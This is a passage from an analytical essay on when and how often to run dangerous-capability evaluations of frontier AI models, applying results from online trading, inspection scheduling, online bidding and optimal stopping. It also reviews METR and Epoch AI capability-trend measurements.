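The effect is stronger for whole evaluations. A tester with one evaluation and no fallback has to run it immediately and can guarantee only a ratio of 16. With three evaluations and no fallback, the same balancing method puts the triggers at 1, 1.90 and 5.52, for a ratio of 5.70, compared with 2.94 with a fallback. Before calculating precise triggers, a tester should find out what testing would still be possible if access ended tomorrow. Even a mediocre substitute test, agreed in advance, makes it much safer to hold evaluations back.

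Random triggers also become riskier without a fallback. In *Risk-Sensitive Online Selection with Bounded Adaptivity*, Nekouyan, Sun and colleagues (2026) study a seller who offers k identical units to a stream of buyers and can change the price only a limited number of times. They prove that the best average ratio is 1 + ln(M/m) regardless of how many price changes are allowed, even if none are. One random trigger for all k evaluations is therefore as good on average as a separate trigger for each.

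Bad draws are much worse with a single trigger, though. Nekouyan and colleagues report that a seller who uses a single random price often does worse than one who uses fixed prices, and sometimes sells nothing. They instead draw one random number and derive every price from it, keeping each price within its own interval. A tester with four evaluations on the running scale would run the first immediately. The draw would place the second trigger between 1 and 2.43, the third between 2.43 and 6.23, and the fourth between 6.23 and 16, with a higher draw raising all three. On a gradual climb that stops at 6, the tester would always run at least two evaluations, whereas a single random trigger for all four would leave a 26% chance of running none.

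Testing can involve a limit like the one on price changes, since a developer and an institute that write triggers into an agreement may be able to renegotiate only once or twice. According to Nekouyan and colleagues' results, a tester who cares only about the average loses nothing from such a limit. A tester who worries about the worst draws should ask for more steps in the original agreement.

### Do the values add up?

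All of these results add the values of separate runs, as one would add sums of money. If the value climbs to 16 and the tester has three evaluations, the best total in hindsight is 48, which the tester can reach only by running three full evaluations on the same model. But running the same biological uplift trial three times on one model would be mostly a waste.

The triggers have the same flaw. The version of k-search that Lee and colleagues use lets a seller trade several units at one price. If the level jumped from 2 to 8, it would pass the triggers at 2.94 and 4.83 at once, and the tester would run two evaluations of the same model. Allowing only one evaluation per model doesn't help much, because a slightly updated version might arrive a week later and use up the second evaluation.

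Adding the values of separate runs is more reasonable if the runs are different tests. A biological uplift trial, a cyber exercise and a test of autonomous work cover separate dangers, so running all three on the strongest model could plausibly be worth three times as much as running one. Repeating a test with better elicitation may also add something, since OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on capability. But a model can be far ahead in cyber and ordinary in biology, in which case a single capability path no longer describes the tester's problem.

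At the opposite extreme, only the highest level tested counts and everything below it is worthless once a better model has had its evaluation. The best triggers then divide the range into steps of equal proportion, because the worst loss is the ratio between neighbouring triggers. With k evaluations the guarantee is

$$\left(\frac{M}{m}\right)^{1/(k+1)}$$

Two evaluations have triggers at 2.52 and 6.35, the same pair that one bit of perfect advice produced for a single evaluation. A second run makes the advice unnecessary, since the tester can use the lower trigger and still have an evaluation left for the upper one. With three evaluations, the triggers are 2, 4 and 8. Each set of triggers does best under its own assumption:

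| Triggers for three evaluations | Worst ratio if values add up | Worst ratio if only the highest level counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2.94, 4.83, 8.58 | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| 2, 4, 8 | 3.43 | 2 |

The truth is probably somewhere between these extremes, and doubling looks like the safer choice for a tester who doesn't know where. Its ratio is 17% worse than the best possible if values add up, whereas the ratio for the k-search triggers is 47% worse if only the highest level counts. Doubling is also easier to explain to a developer.

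Values also don't simply add up within a single evaluation, because the first hours spent on a model are worth more than later ones. Lin and colleagues allow for such diminishing returns within each period. In their main example, selling more at once pushes down the price, and CR-Pursuit's competitive ratio still exceeds the lower bound of 1 + ln(M/m) by at most 1/3. That would mean a ratio of at most about 4.11 on the running scale. But the values of different periods are still added together, so a tester could spread the budget over near-identical models, collect the valuable first hours on each, and seem to learn a great deal.

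The opposite problem is more serious, because half an evaluation may produce no useful results. Experts may need weeks to learn how to get the best out of a model, and a human uplift trial with too few participants can't distinguish a real effect from chance. The assumption of diminishing returns rules out such a slow start. Suppose a test produces nothing useful with fewer than 300 of the 1,000 hours. On the worst path with four new highs, the threat-based policy would spend 250 hours on each model, and none of the four tests would produce anything useful. Three evaluations of 333 hours each would avoid this, and the fixed cost of starting each run is a further reason to run fewer.

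## Catching a threshold crossing that only a test can reveal

A currency trader sees the price before acting, but a tester learns what a model can do only by running a full evaluation. A tester therefore can't follow a rule such as "evaluate when capability reaches 4", and the rules for search and trading have to use a proxy for capability instead. This difference matters even more when the tester wants to catch a threshold crossing, because only a test can reveal it.

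The tester can still plan the search if a related quantity is visible throughout. Suppose that effective compute rises from m = 1, the level of today's models, to M = 16, and that the tester can track it at no cost. The dangerous capability appears at an unknown crossing point T on this scale, and all models at or above T have it. Suppose also, for now, that a full evaluation always shows correctly whether a model has crossed T. The overshoot is the level of the first test at or above T, divided by T. The calculations on this scale are new, although several apply published formulas.

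### Spacing a fixed number of tests

The overshoot is worst when the crossing lies just above a level already tested, because the crossing then goes undetected until the next test. With tests at 4 and 16, a crossing slightly above 4 is detected at 16, which is an overshoot by a factor of almost 4. A schedule's worst overshoot is therefore the largest ratio between neighbouring test levels, counting m as the starting point. The last test has to be at M, or a late crossing could go unnoticed.

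The k ratios between m and M multiply to M/m, so narrowing one gap widens another. The largest ratio is as small as possible when all of them are equal:

$$\text{worst overshoot} = \left(\frac{M}{m}\right)^{1/k}$$

| Tests k | Test levels when M/m = 16 | Worst overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 4, 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.52, 6.35, 16 | 2.52 |
| 4 | 2, 4, 8, 16 | 2 |
| 8 | every factor of 1.41 | 1.41 |

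The k-search triggers would do badly here. Three evaluations at 2.94, 4.83 and 8.58 would miss a crossing at 10 completely.

A promise to install safeguards can replace the last test. If the developer promises to install them at level 16 regardless of the test results, three tests at 2, 4 and 8 are enough to keep the worst overshoot at 2. In general, such a promise improves the guarantee with $k$ tests to $(M/m)^{1/(k+1)}$. However, the developer might install the safeguards before they are needed.

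The tester can fix the whole schedule in advance, since each test before the crossing shows only that the model hasn't reached the threshold yet. Real evaluations also produce scores, and if a model nearly passes at level 4, the tester has good reason to test again before level 8. But a low score improves the guarantee only if it reliably means that the crossing is some distance away.

Operations researchers have studied similar problems for decades, mostly for machines whose failures only an inspection can reveal. In *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections*, an inspector has exactly N inspections in a finite period and suffers a loss that grows with the time an event remains undetected. The inspector looks for a random schedule that minimizes the worst-case expected loss. The overshoot problem has the same form if one measures effective compute on a logarithmic scale, where equal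 growth factors become equal distances.

Related work also helps with the number of tests. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* adds the cost of checking to the expected loss from undetected failure and minimises the sum. A simple version for the running example counts the harm of overshoot in doublings and expresses it in units of one evaluation's cost. If each doubling does as much harm as h evaluations cost, the worst total is

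$$k + \frac{4h}{k}$$

because k tests leave a worst overshoot of 4/k doublings. The total is lowest at k = 2√h. Four evaluations are right if a doubling of overshoot is as bad as the cost of four evaluations. If it is four times worse than that, the tester needs only twice as many. The hard part is estimating h, and the square root at least makes errors in it less damaging.

### Should tests become more frequent at higher levels?

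Under the equal-growth rule, the absolute gaps between tests widen as scale rises, so a training run that uses compute at a steady rate would go longer and longer between tests. This may seem careless near the dangerous end of the scale. In *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, Hillebrandt (2023) recommended instead that developers run automatic checks at exponentially shorter intervals once a training run passes $10^{22}$ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure training compute. Training would stop if the model began to improve abruptly.

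The two recommendations partly concern different tests, because Hillebrandt's automatic checks cost far less than full evaluations. They also differ on where the danger lies, since equal growth protects equally against a crossing anywhere on the scale, whereas Hillebrandt worries most about models that approach or overtake the previous frontier. A tester who has good reason to expect the crossing in the upper half should put more tests there.

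The choice also depends on how harm increases. A tester who cares about the difference between the detected level and T, instead of their ratio, should use equal steps:

| Four tests | Worst ratio | Worst difference |
|---|---|---|
| Equal growth: 2, 4, 8, 16 | 2 | 8 |
| Equal steps: 4.75, 8.5, 12.25, 16 | 4.75 | 3.75 |

The gaps between tests should shrink only if harm rises faster than the level does. For example, if harm rises with the square of the level, the best levels for four tests are about 8.0, 11.3, 13.9 and 16.

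Equal growth is also the natural choice if each doubling seems equally likely to contain the crossing. According to *Planning Life Tests in which Units are Inspected for Failure* (1986), inspecting products at equal time intervals can be inefficient when they become less likely to fail as they age, and equal spacing in the logarithm of time is an attractive alternative. Those inspections are used to estimate how long products last, so the result lends only some support to using the same spacing for detection.

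### Testing by the calendar

Testing at equal time intervals produces equal growth factors only if the level grows exponentially at a steady rate. With a doubling time D and an interval τ between tests, the level grows by the same factor each time, and the overshoot can reach

$$2^{\tau/D}$$

If the level doubles every six months, testing every six months keeps the overshoot below a factor of 2. If the level doubles every three months, the same schedule allows an overshoot of up to a factor of 4. If it doubles only once a year, the overshoot stays below a factor of about 1.41, but the tester runs twice as many tests as needed to keep it below 2.

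Suppose a tester plans four evaluations over two years, one every six months, and expects effective compute to double between them. The first year goes as planned, with tests at levels 2 and 4. Progress then becomes twice as fast, so the third test takes place at level 16, the end of the planned range, with one evaluation still unused. If the threshold was just above 4, the crossing went unnoticed for almost six months. A schedule tied to effective compute would have included a test at level 8, three months after the second test.

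That schedule requires promptly and honestly reported figures for effective compute, which an outside evaluator may not have. A sensible compromise is to test at each doubling and also set a maximum time between tests, in case the figures are wrong.

Evaluations also take time, and the level keeps rising while they run. If an evaluation takes time $d$ and the level doubles every $D$, the overshoot can be larger by a factor of $2^{d/D}$ when the result arrives. With a one-month evaluation and a six-month doubling time, a worst overshoot of 2 becomes about 2.24. Starting each test after the level has grown by a factor of 1.78, instead of 2, would keep the worst overshoot at about 2.

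### Looking for a precursor

Developers often test for a less dangerous precursor capability that they expect to appear first, so that they have time to prepare. The safety buffer that Shah and colleagues propose is based on this idea. Ideally, if the precursor is already past its threshold when a test detects it, the overshoot uses up only part of the buffer.

Suppose the dangerous capability appears at b times the level of the precursor, and the tester evaluates each time the level grows by a factor of g. The tester will find the precursor by the time the level reaches g times the point where the precursor appeared, so there is some warning as long as g is less than b. If b is 3 and the tester evaluates at every doubling, the level must still grow by at least a factor of 1.5 after the precursor is found before the danger appears. If b is only 1.5, the precursor and the danger can both appear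 between two tests. Guaranteeing a warning across the scale in the running example would then take seven tests instead of four.

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe this failure as testing too infrequently for the true gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability. They also raise a more serious possibility, that a third factor produces both at the same time. In that case, no testing schedule gives any warning. They argue that developers have little evidence for the gaps they rely on, and that capabilities need not appear in a predictable order.

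Their objection seems right about guarantees, because the value of b is an assumption about AI development that cannot be derived from scheduling theory. Testing for a precursor can still be worthwhile, since even an unreliable warning may help. But a developer that cannot defend the size of its safety buffer should not use the buffer as a reason to test less often.

Barnett and Thiergart also point out that better algorithms or improvements after training can raise capabilities without more training compute. The tester's scale therefore has to include those changes. If new tools make an existing model much more capable, the tester may need to evaluate it again.

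### When each test costs more than the last

So far, we have assumed that every test costs the same. If stronger models are more expensive to evaluate, the tester's problem resembles *online bidding*, which *The Pareto Frontier of Randomized Learning-Augmented Online Bidding* (Degryse, Zaakour and colleagues, 2026) describes in general form. A player submits increasing bids until one reaches a hidden target T, and pays the sum of all the bids. A player who knew T would bid exactly T once. The competitive ratio is the total paid divided by T.

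For a tester, a bid of x means evaluating a model at level x, at a cost proportional to x. Suppose that each test is at r times the level of the one before. The costs form a geometric series, so the total up to and including a test at x is at most xr/(r − 1). In the worst case, T lies just above the previous test, at x/r. The ratio is then at most

$$\frac{r^2}{r-1}$$

which is lowest at r = 2, where it equals 4. In the running example, with a crossing just above 8, the tests at 2, 4, 8 and 16 cost 30 in total. One perfectly timed test would have cost 8, so the ratio is 3.75.

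No fixed schedule can guarantee a ratio below 4 on a scale without an upper limit. Chrobak, Kenyon and colleagues, in *Oblivious Medians via Online Bidding*, give a short proof. Let $s_n$ be the total after n bids, and let $y_n = s_{n+1}/s_n$ be the factor by which the next bid increases it. If a schedule had a ratio below some a < 4, the totals would have to satisfy

$$y_{n+1} < a\left(1-\frac{1}{y_n}\right) \le \frac{a}{4}\,y_n$$

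The last step holds because 1 − 1/y is at most y/4. The growth factors would therefore keep shrinking until they fell below 1. But adding a bid cannot lower the total, so no such schedule exists.

A random starting point lowers the expected ratio. The tester draws a random number ξ between 0 and 1 and tests at $r^{\xi}$, $r^{1+\xi}$, $r^{2+\xi}$ and so on. The expected ratio is then r/ln r. Its minimum is e, about 2.72, reached at r = e. Chrobak and colleagues prove that no random schedule has a lower expected ratio.

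Random draws were risky for a tester with a single evaluation, because an unlucky trigger could mean no test at all. In online bidding, the draw only shifts the schedule, so the risk is small. *Pure Tail Constraints for Online Problems* (Basiak, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2026) shows that the random schedule with r = e never has a ratio above about 4.30. With r = 2, the worst ratio is 4 and the average is about 2.89. The paper also proves that the random schedules with r from 2 to e offer the best possible trade-off between the average and worst-case ratios.

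Online bidding counts only the money that the tester spends on evaluations and ignores the harm from late detection. Fortunately, a tester who wants less overshoot pays little for it when costs rise in this way:

| Growth factor r, also the worst overshoot | Total cost divided by cost of latest test | Worst total divided by cost of one test at T |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 | 7.2 |
| 1.41 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
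| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 5.3 |

Reducing the factor from 2 to 1.41 doubles the number of tests but raises the worst-case total cost by only about 21%, because the early tests are cheap compared with the last one. If every test cost the same, the total would double. A tester who expects costs to rise should therefore not skip early evaluations to save money.

The best factor depends on how fast costs rise with the level $x$. If the cost of a test grows as $x^a$, costs should still double from one test to the next, so the level should grow by a factor of $2^{1/a}$. When costs rise with the square of the level, this means testing each time the level grows by a factor of 1.41. When they rise with its square root, the cheapest schedule tests only each time the level quadruples, which is probably too seldom if the danger is serious.

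Doubling costs also make budgeting harder. Each test costs slightly more than all the earlier ones combined, so an agency that has spent half its money cannot afford the next one. However, the guarantee doesn't depend on knowing M. Degryse and colleagues note that multiplying all bids and the target by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged, so a tester can extend the schedule as long as capability keeps rising.

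### How strong the tests need to be

A well-timed evaluation can still miss a crossing if its tests are weak. In the model by Bova and colleagues, if tests have a constant detection rate ρ per unit of danger, the estimate is more than g units too low with probability $e^{-\rho g}$. On average it is about 1/ρ units too low, a shortfall they call "bias". Tests therefore underestimate the danger by about half a unit on average when ρ is 2, and by about two units when ρ is 0.5.

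Bova and colleagues illustrate the consequences on a danger scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5 and danger rising by one unit per time step. They compare strong tests with weak ones that detect danger at a quarter of the rate. In one variant, both detection rates drop to 0.1 above level 6, as might happen if nobody had paid for harder tests. The published results are consistent with initial rates of 2 and 0.5.

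| Tests | Average delay, if detected | Chance of never detecting the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Strong throughout | 0.5 | almost none |
| Weak throughout | 1.5 | just under 10% |
| Strong, but poor above level 6 | just under 0.5 | about 10% |
| Weak, and poor above level 6 | 1.27 | about 40% |

The average delay is misleading on its own. For the weak tests, it falls from 1.5 to 1.27 when coverage above level 6 disappears, because it leaves out undetected crossings. If the threshold lies above the point where coverage ends, the chance of missing the crossing exceeds 80%.

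The opposite mistake is to build good tests only for severe dangers. In another simulation, testing is poor up to level 6 and better above it. The estimate falls far behind the true level before the threshold, and the average delay increases by about one time step. Policymakers would see little sign of rising danger, and the estimate might then jump sharply.

This is why the advice is to divide effort between the current frontier and more severe dangers. Tests near the frontier show how fast danger is rising, while harder tests limit the delay in detecting it if it rises faster than expected. Bova and colleagues also warn that if the work is postponed, the same coverage requires more investment in less time. The advice is mostly about what an evaluation contains, so a tester can combine it with any schedule. An evaluation at level 8 should include tasks well beyond the suspected threshold,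 since tasks that stop at the threshold leave little chance of detecting a crossing later.

The numbers are only illustrative. The simulations place all dangers on a single scale and assume that tests never produce false positives. They also assume that a test for danger above the model's true level always fails. Where tests accumulate over time, their results persist as long as the tests do not change. Bova and colleagues say that they couldn't yet infer detection rates from real evaluations and that such assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice.

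The delay calculation also assumes that testing keeps pace with rising danger, so all of the delay comes from weak tests. For a tester with four evaluations, the gaps between tests add further delay. Suppose that the running scale also measures danger, the crossing lies just above 4, and tests detect danger at a rate of 0.5 per unit. An evaluation at level 8 then finds the crossing with probability 86%. Adding another at 5.66 gives a 56% chance of finding it earlier but, in this model, leaves the overall chance of finding it by level 8 at 86%, whereas better tests would raise both chances.

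### When a test can miss the crossing

A model may fail a task only because the tester used the wrong method, so a negative result gives just a lower bound on capability. Barnett and Thiergart cite a case in which that bound was far too low. In CyberSecEval 2, a set of cybersecurity tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a class of memory errors called buffer overflows. When Project Naptime later gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

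A negative result is more informative when the evaluator has better access than an attacker would, such as the ability to fine-tune the model or use a version without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart write that to assess misuse, evaluators need to find only the capabilities that humans could bring out. A system acting on its own might use abilities that no human has managed to elicit, so a negative result is less informative about that risk.

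The chance that a test misses a crossing affects the schedule. Suppose a tester initially gives even odds that the model has crossed. If a test has an 80% chance of detecting a crossing that has already happened, one negative result lowers the probability of a crossing from 50% to 17%, and a second lowers it to 4%. If the chance of detection is 50%, the figures are 33% and 20%. Often nobody can justify the starting odds. *A minimax optimal stop rule in reliability checking* (1998) studies that case for a machine that may have a defect, weighing the cost of each further test against a fine for an undetected defect.

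If misses are independent and each test is at a times the level of the previous one, the overshoot is a with probability p, $a^2$ with probability p(1 − p), and so on. For a crossing just above a test level, the expected overshoot is

$$\frac{pa}{1-a(1-p)}$$

With tests at every doubling, the expected overshoot is a factor of 2.67 if each test detects the crossing with probability p = 0.8, compared with 2 if tests never miss. It rises to 6 at p = 0.6. At p = 0.5 it is infinite on an unlimited scale, because each additional miss doubles the overshoot but is only half as likely. Testing at every factor of 1.41 lowers the expected overshoot at p = 0.5 to 2.41.

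Coleman and Morales-Ponce (2025), in *Linear Search with Probabilistic Detection and Variable Speeds*, find the same limit for a robot that searches a line for a target and may pass it without noticing. The expected search time is finite only if the growth factor is below 1/(1 − p). They use a factor of 2/(2 − p), which also gives the cheapest equal-growth schedule for online bidding with tests that can miss. The expected total cost is then at most 4/p times the cost of one test at the crossing. With p = 0.8, the tester would test at every 1.67-fold increase, and the expected total would be at most 5 times that cost. With p = 0.5, the factor is 1.33 and the bound is 8 times.

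A tester whose evaluations can miss a crossing must choose between repeating each test at once and using the extra tests at new levels. *Probabilistically Faulty Searching on a Half-Line* (Bonato, Georgiou and colleagues, 2020) shows that a robot searching outwards from one end of a line does better if it sometimes turns back early to search covered ground again. A tester has less need to turn back if later models keep the dangerous capability, because every later evaluation is then another chance to detect the same crossing.

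Suppose a tester has six evaluations, each with probability p = 0.8 of detecting a crossing that has already happened. The tester could run two at each of the levels 2.52, 6.35 and 16, or one each time the level rises by a factor of 1.59. For a crossing just above 1, both schedules have a 96% chance of detection by level 2.52, but the evenly spread schedule is better because it also has an 80% chance of detection by level 1.59. Repeating a test has an advantage only near the top of the range. After a crossing above 10.1, the spread schedule has only one test left, at level 16, and a second evaluation there would raise the chance of detection from 80% to 96%.

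A tester who wants a 95% chance of keeping the overshoot to 2 needs several tests within each doubling:

| Detection probability p | Tests per doubling | Growth factor between tests | Tests from level 1 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1.41 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 1.19 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.15 | 20 |

These numbers exclude a possible repeat at the top of the range. Even so, a tester with only four evaluations can't come close to this standard unless each one is very reliable. It may then be better to run fewer, stronger tests. One evaluation with twice the effort is better than two separate ones only if it raises the detection probability from p to more than 1 − (1 − p)². For p = 0.5, the stronger test would have to detect more than 75% of crossings.

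Research on inspections treats unreliable tests more completely. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives exact schedules for tests that take time and can fail, but requires knowing the probability distribution of the system's failure time. *Inspection schedules when the lifetime distribution of a single-unit system is completely unknown* (2001) drops that requirement and looks for schedules with the lowest worst-case cost, again allowing for imperfect and time-consuming inspections. Capability testers could adapt these methods if they could estimate the cost of an undetected crossing and the reliability of their tests.

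The assumption of independent misses is probably too optimistic. If a team lacks the right tools, running the same evaluation again will usually fail for the same reason. More runs with the original CyberSecEval 2 setup would probably have kept finding a low success rate, whereas new supporting software changed the result at once. If there is a 10% chance that a method cannot reveal the capability at all, repeating that method can never raise the chance of detection above 90%, which is below the 95% standard. A tester should therefore change the method between evaluations, for example by bringing in a different team or new tools.

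## What can be assumed about the capability path

The trigger rules for search and trading require only the lower and upper limits of the capability path. A tester who knows more about the path can use a better rule, and mathematicians have worked out how much better for several kinds of knowledge. The rules with the strongest guarantees also require facts about AI progress that perhaps nobody has. As before, the figures on the running scale are new calculations.

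### If the tester knows the odds

Suppose that the level of each new model is an independent draw from a distribution that the tester knows. The best rule comes from working backwards. With one model left, the tester should evaluate it whatever its level. With two left, the tester should evaluate the next one only if its level exceeds the average level of the last. If $v_n$ is the average result with n models still to come, then

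$$v_n = E[\max(X,\, v_{n-1})]$$

where X is the level of the next model, and $v_{n-1}$ is the trigger for it.

If there are four models, and each model's level is equally likely to fall in any doubling between 1 and 16, the triggers for the first three are 8.24, 7.11 and 5.41, and the tester accepts any level for the last. The average result is 9.07, which is 90% of the 10.03 average achievable with perfect hindsight. The fixed trigger of 4 guarantees only a quarter of the best result.

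The triggers fall because the tester is running out of chances. This makes sense when draws are independent, like offers for a house from unrelated buyers, but it makes little sense for frontier AI, because developers build on what they already have. After a model at level 7, the next frontier model is much more likely to be above 7 than at 2.

This rule also lets the tester see each level for free. Martin Weitzman's 1979 problem, known as Pandora's box, charges for looking and so comes closer to a full evaluation. Fisch, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box*, restate his solution. Each box has a hidden value V with a known distribution, and opening it costs c. The searcher may stop at any time and keep the best value found so far. The reservation price u of a box is the value at which opening it is just worth the cost:

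$$E[(V-u)^+] = c$$

Here $(V-u)^+$ is the amount by which V exceeds u, or zero if it doesn't. The searcher opens the boxes in descending order of u and stops once the best value found exceeds the u of every unopened box.

Suppose a tester wants to find the most capable of several stored models, and each full evaluation costs 1. Model A is equally likely to be at level 4 or 16, and model B at 8 or 12. Both average 10, but A's reservation price is 14 and B's is 10, so the tester should evaluate A first. If A is at 16, the tester can stop. Starting with A earns 11.5 on average after costs, compared with 11 for starting with B. The less certain model comes first because a high result saves the cost of the other evaluation.

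Fisch and colleagues use the rule to choose which AI model should answer a query. Their system always has a rough estimate of how well each model will do and can get a more accurate one at between 1.6 and more than 7,000 times the cost. It matched the quality of a system that gets every more accurate estimate, while using far fewer of them.

A tester with a proxy and a few full evaluations has a similar choice, but much less data. Fisch and colleagues could measure how their two estimates relate to actual performance, using 16,512 problems in the mathematics experiment alone. A tester might have only a dozen past evaluations, all of older models. The tester may also lose access to a model, whereas the boxes in Pandora's problem stay available until she opens them.

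### Known odds in an awkward order

The *prophet inequality*, a classic result in probability theory, applies when each model has its own distribution and an adversary chooses the order in which the models arrive. The levels must still be independent, and the tester must know the distributions. Using a single trigger, the tester gets, on average, at least half of what someone with perfect hindsight would get.

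Let B be the average value of the highest level, and set the trigger at p = B/2. Let q be the probability that some model reaches it. The tester earns p with probability q, plus any excess over p. For each model, there is a chance of at least 1 − q that no earlier model has reached the trigger, and independence means that this chance doesn't depend on the model's own level. The average excess is therefore at least 1 − q times the sum of the models' average excesses over p, and that sum is at least B − p. Altogether, the tester earns at least

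$$qp + (1-q)(B-p) = p = \frac{B}{2}$$

For the four models above, the trigger would be 5.02. In general, no rule can guarantee more than half of the average level achievable with perfect hindsight. Suppose one model is known to be at level 1, and the next has a 1% chance of being at level 100 and is otherwise at level 0. Choosing either model gives an average level of 1, while choosing with perfect hindsight gives 1.99.

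Without independence, the guarantee can fail. Suppose the level starts at 1. At each step, it doubles or the path ends, with equal odds, and the tester earns nothing if the path ends before reaching the trigger. A path reaches level 8 with probability 1/8, so a trigger of 8 earns 1 on average, and so does every other trigger. The tester can't do better even knowing all the odds. A tester with hindsight would earn the peak, which averages 3 if the level can double up to four times and 51 if it can double up to a hundred times, so the gap grows with the number of possible doublings.

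### The game against Nature

El-Yaniv and colleagues analysed a one-way trading game with the same difficulty. The trader knows the probability distribution of the highest rate, but an adversary called Nature chose that distribution. Knowing the distribution does not improve the trader's guarantee, and the running example shows why.

Suppose that the level climbs gradually to a random peak P and access then ends, with a fallback of 1. Every path earns the tester at least 1/P of the best result, and a path that reaches the trigger p earns a further (p − 1)/P. Write H(p) for the average of 1/P, counting peaks below p as zero. The tester's average share of the best result is then

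$$H(1) + (p-1)\,H(p)$$

This share is the same for every trigger from r to 16 if H(p) = K/(p − 1) over that range, with a suitable constant K. The tester does worst when r = 2.38. The peak is then always at least 2.38, and it reaches 4 with probability 72%, 8 with probability 46%, and 16 with probability 26%.

A tester who knows these odds exactly gets 42% of the best result on average with any trigger from 2.38 to 16, and less with a lower trigger. Splitting the budget across triggers only averages their results, so it can't do better. The threat-based policy guarantees the same 42% (1/2.38) without using the odds, so knowing them doesn't help here.

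Real odds could be more useful than Nature's because nobody designs AI progress to defeat testers. If a forecaster could justify a 60% chance that the path reaches level 16, waiting for 16 would earn at least 60% of the best result on average. But someone unsure about AI progress might well give chances of about 75% for reaching level 4, 50% for 8 and 25% for 16, which is so close to Nature's distribution that it hardly helps a tester choose a trigger.

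### Random order

A tester who has no probabilities for future capability levels could assume that models arrive in random order. The *secretary problem* makes the same assumption about candidates whom an employer interviews one at a time and must accept or reject immediately. The best rule rejects the first 1/e (about 37%) of the candidates and then accepts the next one who is better than all of them. Its chance of finding the best candidate is also about 1/e, however many candidates there are.

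The rule uses only rankings, so it would work with a benchmark that ranks models without measuring how far apart they are. *Online Trading as a Secretary Problem Variant* (2026) extends the approach to an intermediary who buys an item and looks for a buyer. Deciding only by whether the current price is the highest so far does not worsen the best competitive ratio, which is at most about 3.52 on the paper's "strong" measure.

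On a rising path, however, the last model is the best, and the rule always stops before reaching it. With four models at capability levels 2, 4, 8 and 16, the rule skips the first and evaluates the second, at level 4. If the models arrived in random order, it would have a 46% chance of finding the best of the four.

If models arrived in random order, records would also become rare, since the hundredth model would have only a 1% chance of setting one. Frontier developers have instead kept setting records every few months. They also release smaller and cheaper models, so capability goes up and down from one release to the next, but the highest level reached so far never falls.

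### Limited growth from one model to the next

A more believable assumption limits how far the level can move in one step. *Optimal algorithms for online time series search and one‐way trading* (2012) calls such prices "interrelated", because the range of each price depends on the one before. Fung (2017), in *Optimal Online Two-way Trading with Bounded Number of Transactions*, uses the form

$$\frac{p_i}{\beta} \le p_{i+1} \le \alpha\, p_i$$

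and compares it to the rules by which stock exchanges halt trading after large moves. For a tester, α is the largest growth factor from one model to the next. The limit β on falls is less useful, because a tester who loses access drops to the fallback at once.

A tester who can run only one evaluation would gain nothing from knowing that at most four models will appear, each at most twice as capable as the last. The path could still reach 4 and then either climb to 16 or end, so the guarantee would still be 4.

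The growth limit helps a little when the budget is divisible, lowering the ratio from 1.98 to 1.89. The higher figure assumes at most four new highs but no growth limit. With the limit, the threat-based policy does worst when the level doubles every time. It then spends about 6%, 35%, 30% and 28% of the budget on the four models.

The guarantee this limit provides weakens quickly as the period grows. Fung studies a trader who buys a stock and later sells it. With one trade and the same limit α on daily rises and falls, the best ratio over T days is $\alpha^{2T/3}$. For α = 2 and 12 days, this is 256, which is still a very weak guarantee, although a trader who does nothing has a ratio of 4,096.

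The limit is much more useful for catching a threshold crossing. If the level grows by a factor of at most α per model, evaluating every j-th model keeps the overshoot below $\alpha^j$. With α = 2, evaluating every second model keeps it below 4. The tester only needs to count models, not measure effective compute. The count must include models that the developer trains but doesn't release, or more than j growth steps could pass between two tests.

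### What the measurements show

The best-known measurements of AI progress come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimated growth rate of the time horizon depends heavily on which period is used for the fit.

| Period of the fit | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Trigger √(Mm) for that year, with m = 1 |
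|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | about 207 days | 3.4-fold | 1.8 |
| Later readings in 2026 | about 4 months | 8-fold | 2.8 |
| Since 2024, in METR's January 2026 table | 89 days | 17-fold | 4.1 |

Someone who planned a year of evaluations from the longest fit would have set M much too low. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that doubling times change by less than 10% when the analysis allows for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. That reanalysis tests the human times, but the choice of which period to fit matters far more. By May 2026, new models had also exceeded the trend that AISI had fitted to its own cyber tasks.

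Equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without the usual assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, though the assumption holds fairly well outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models crossed the easy range between GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes in METR's table, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes, so some of the fast growth since 2024 could reflect the scale rather than faster improvement in the models.

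Broader indices look steadier. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. In September 2026, it estimated that the index had risen 14 points a year since September 2024, close to the 15 points a year from a fit to data up to December 2025. The index's growth rate had jumped by about 90% in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports acceleration on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers. Another benchmark, WeirdML V2, showed no similar acceleration, though it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

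The same model can appear to be a large advance on one measure and an ordinary one on another. In May 2026, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and many people reacted with alarm. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos was not far off the trend on the ECI. So a limit on growth per model is fairly plausible for general capability but much less so for a single skill, and dangerous-capability tests mostly concern single skills. The ECI also has an arbitrary zero, so its values can't be used in the ratio formulas, though a tester could still schedule an evaluation after every ten points of growth.

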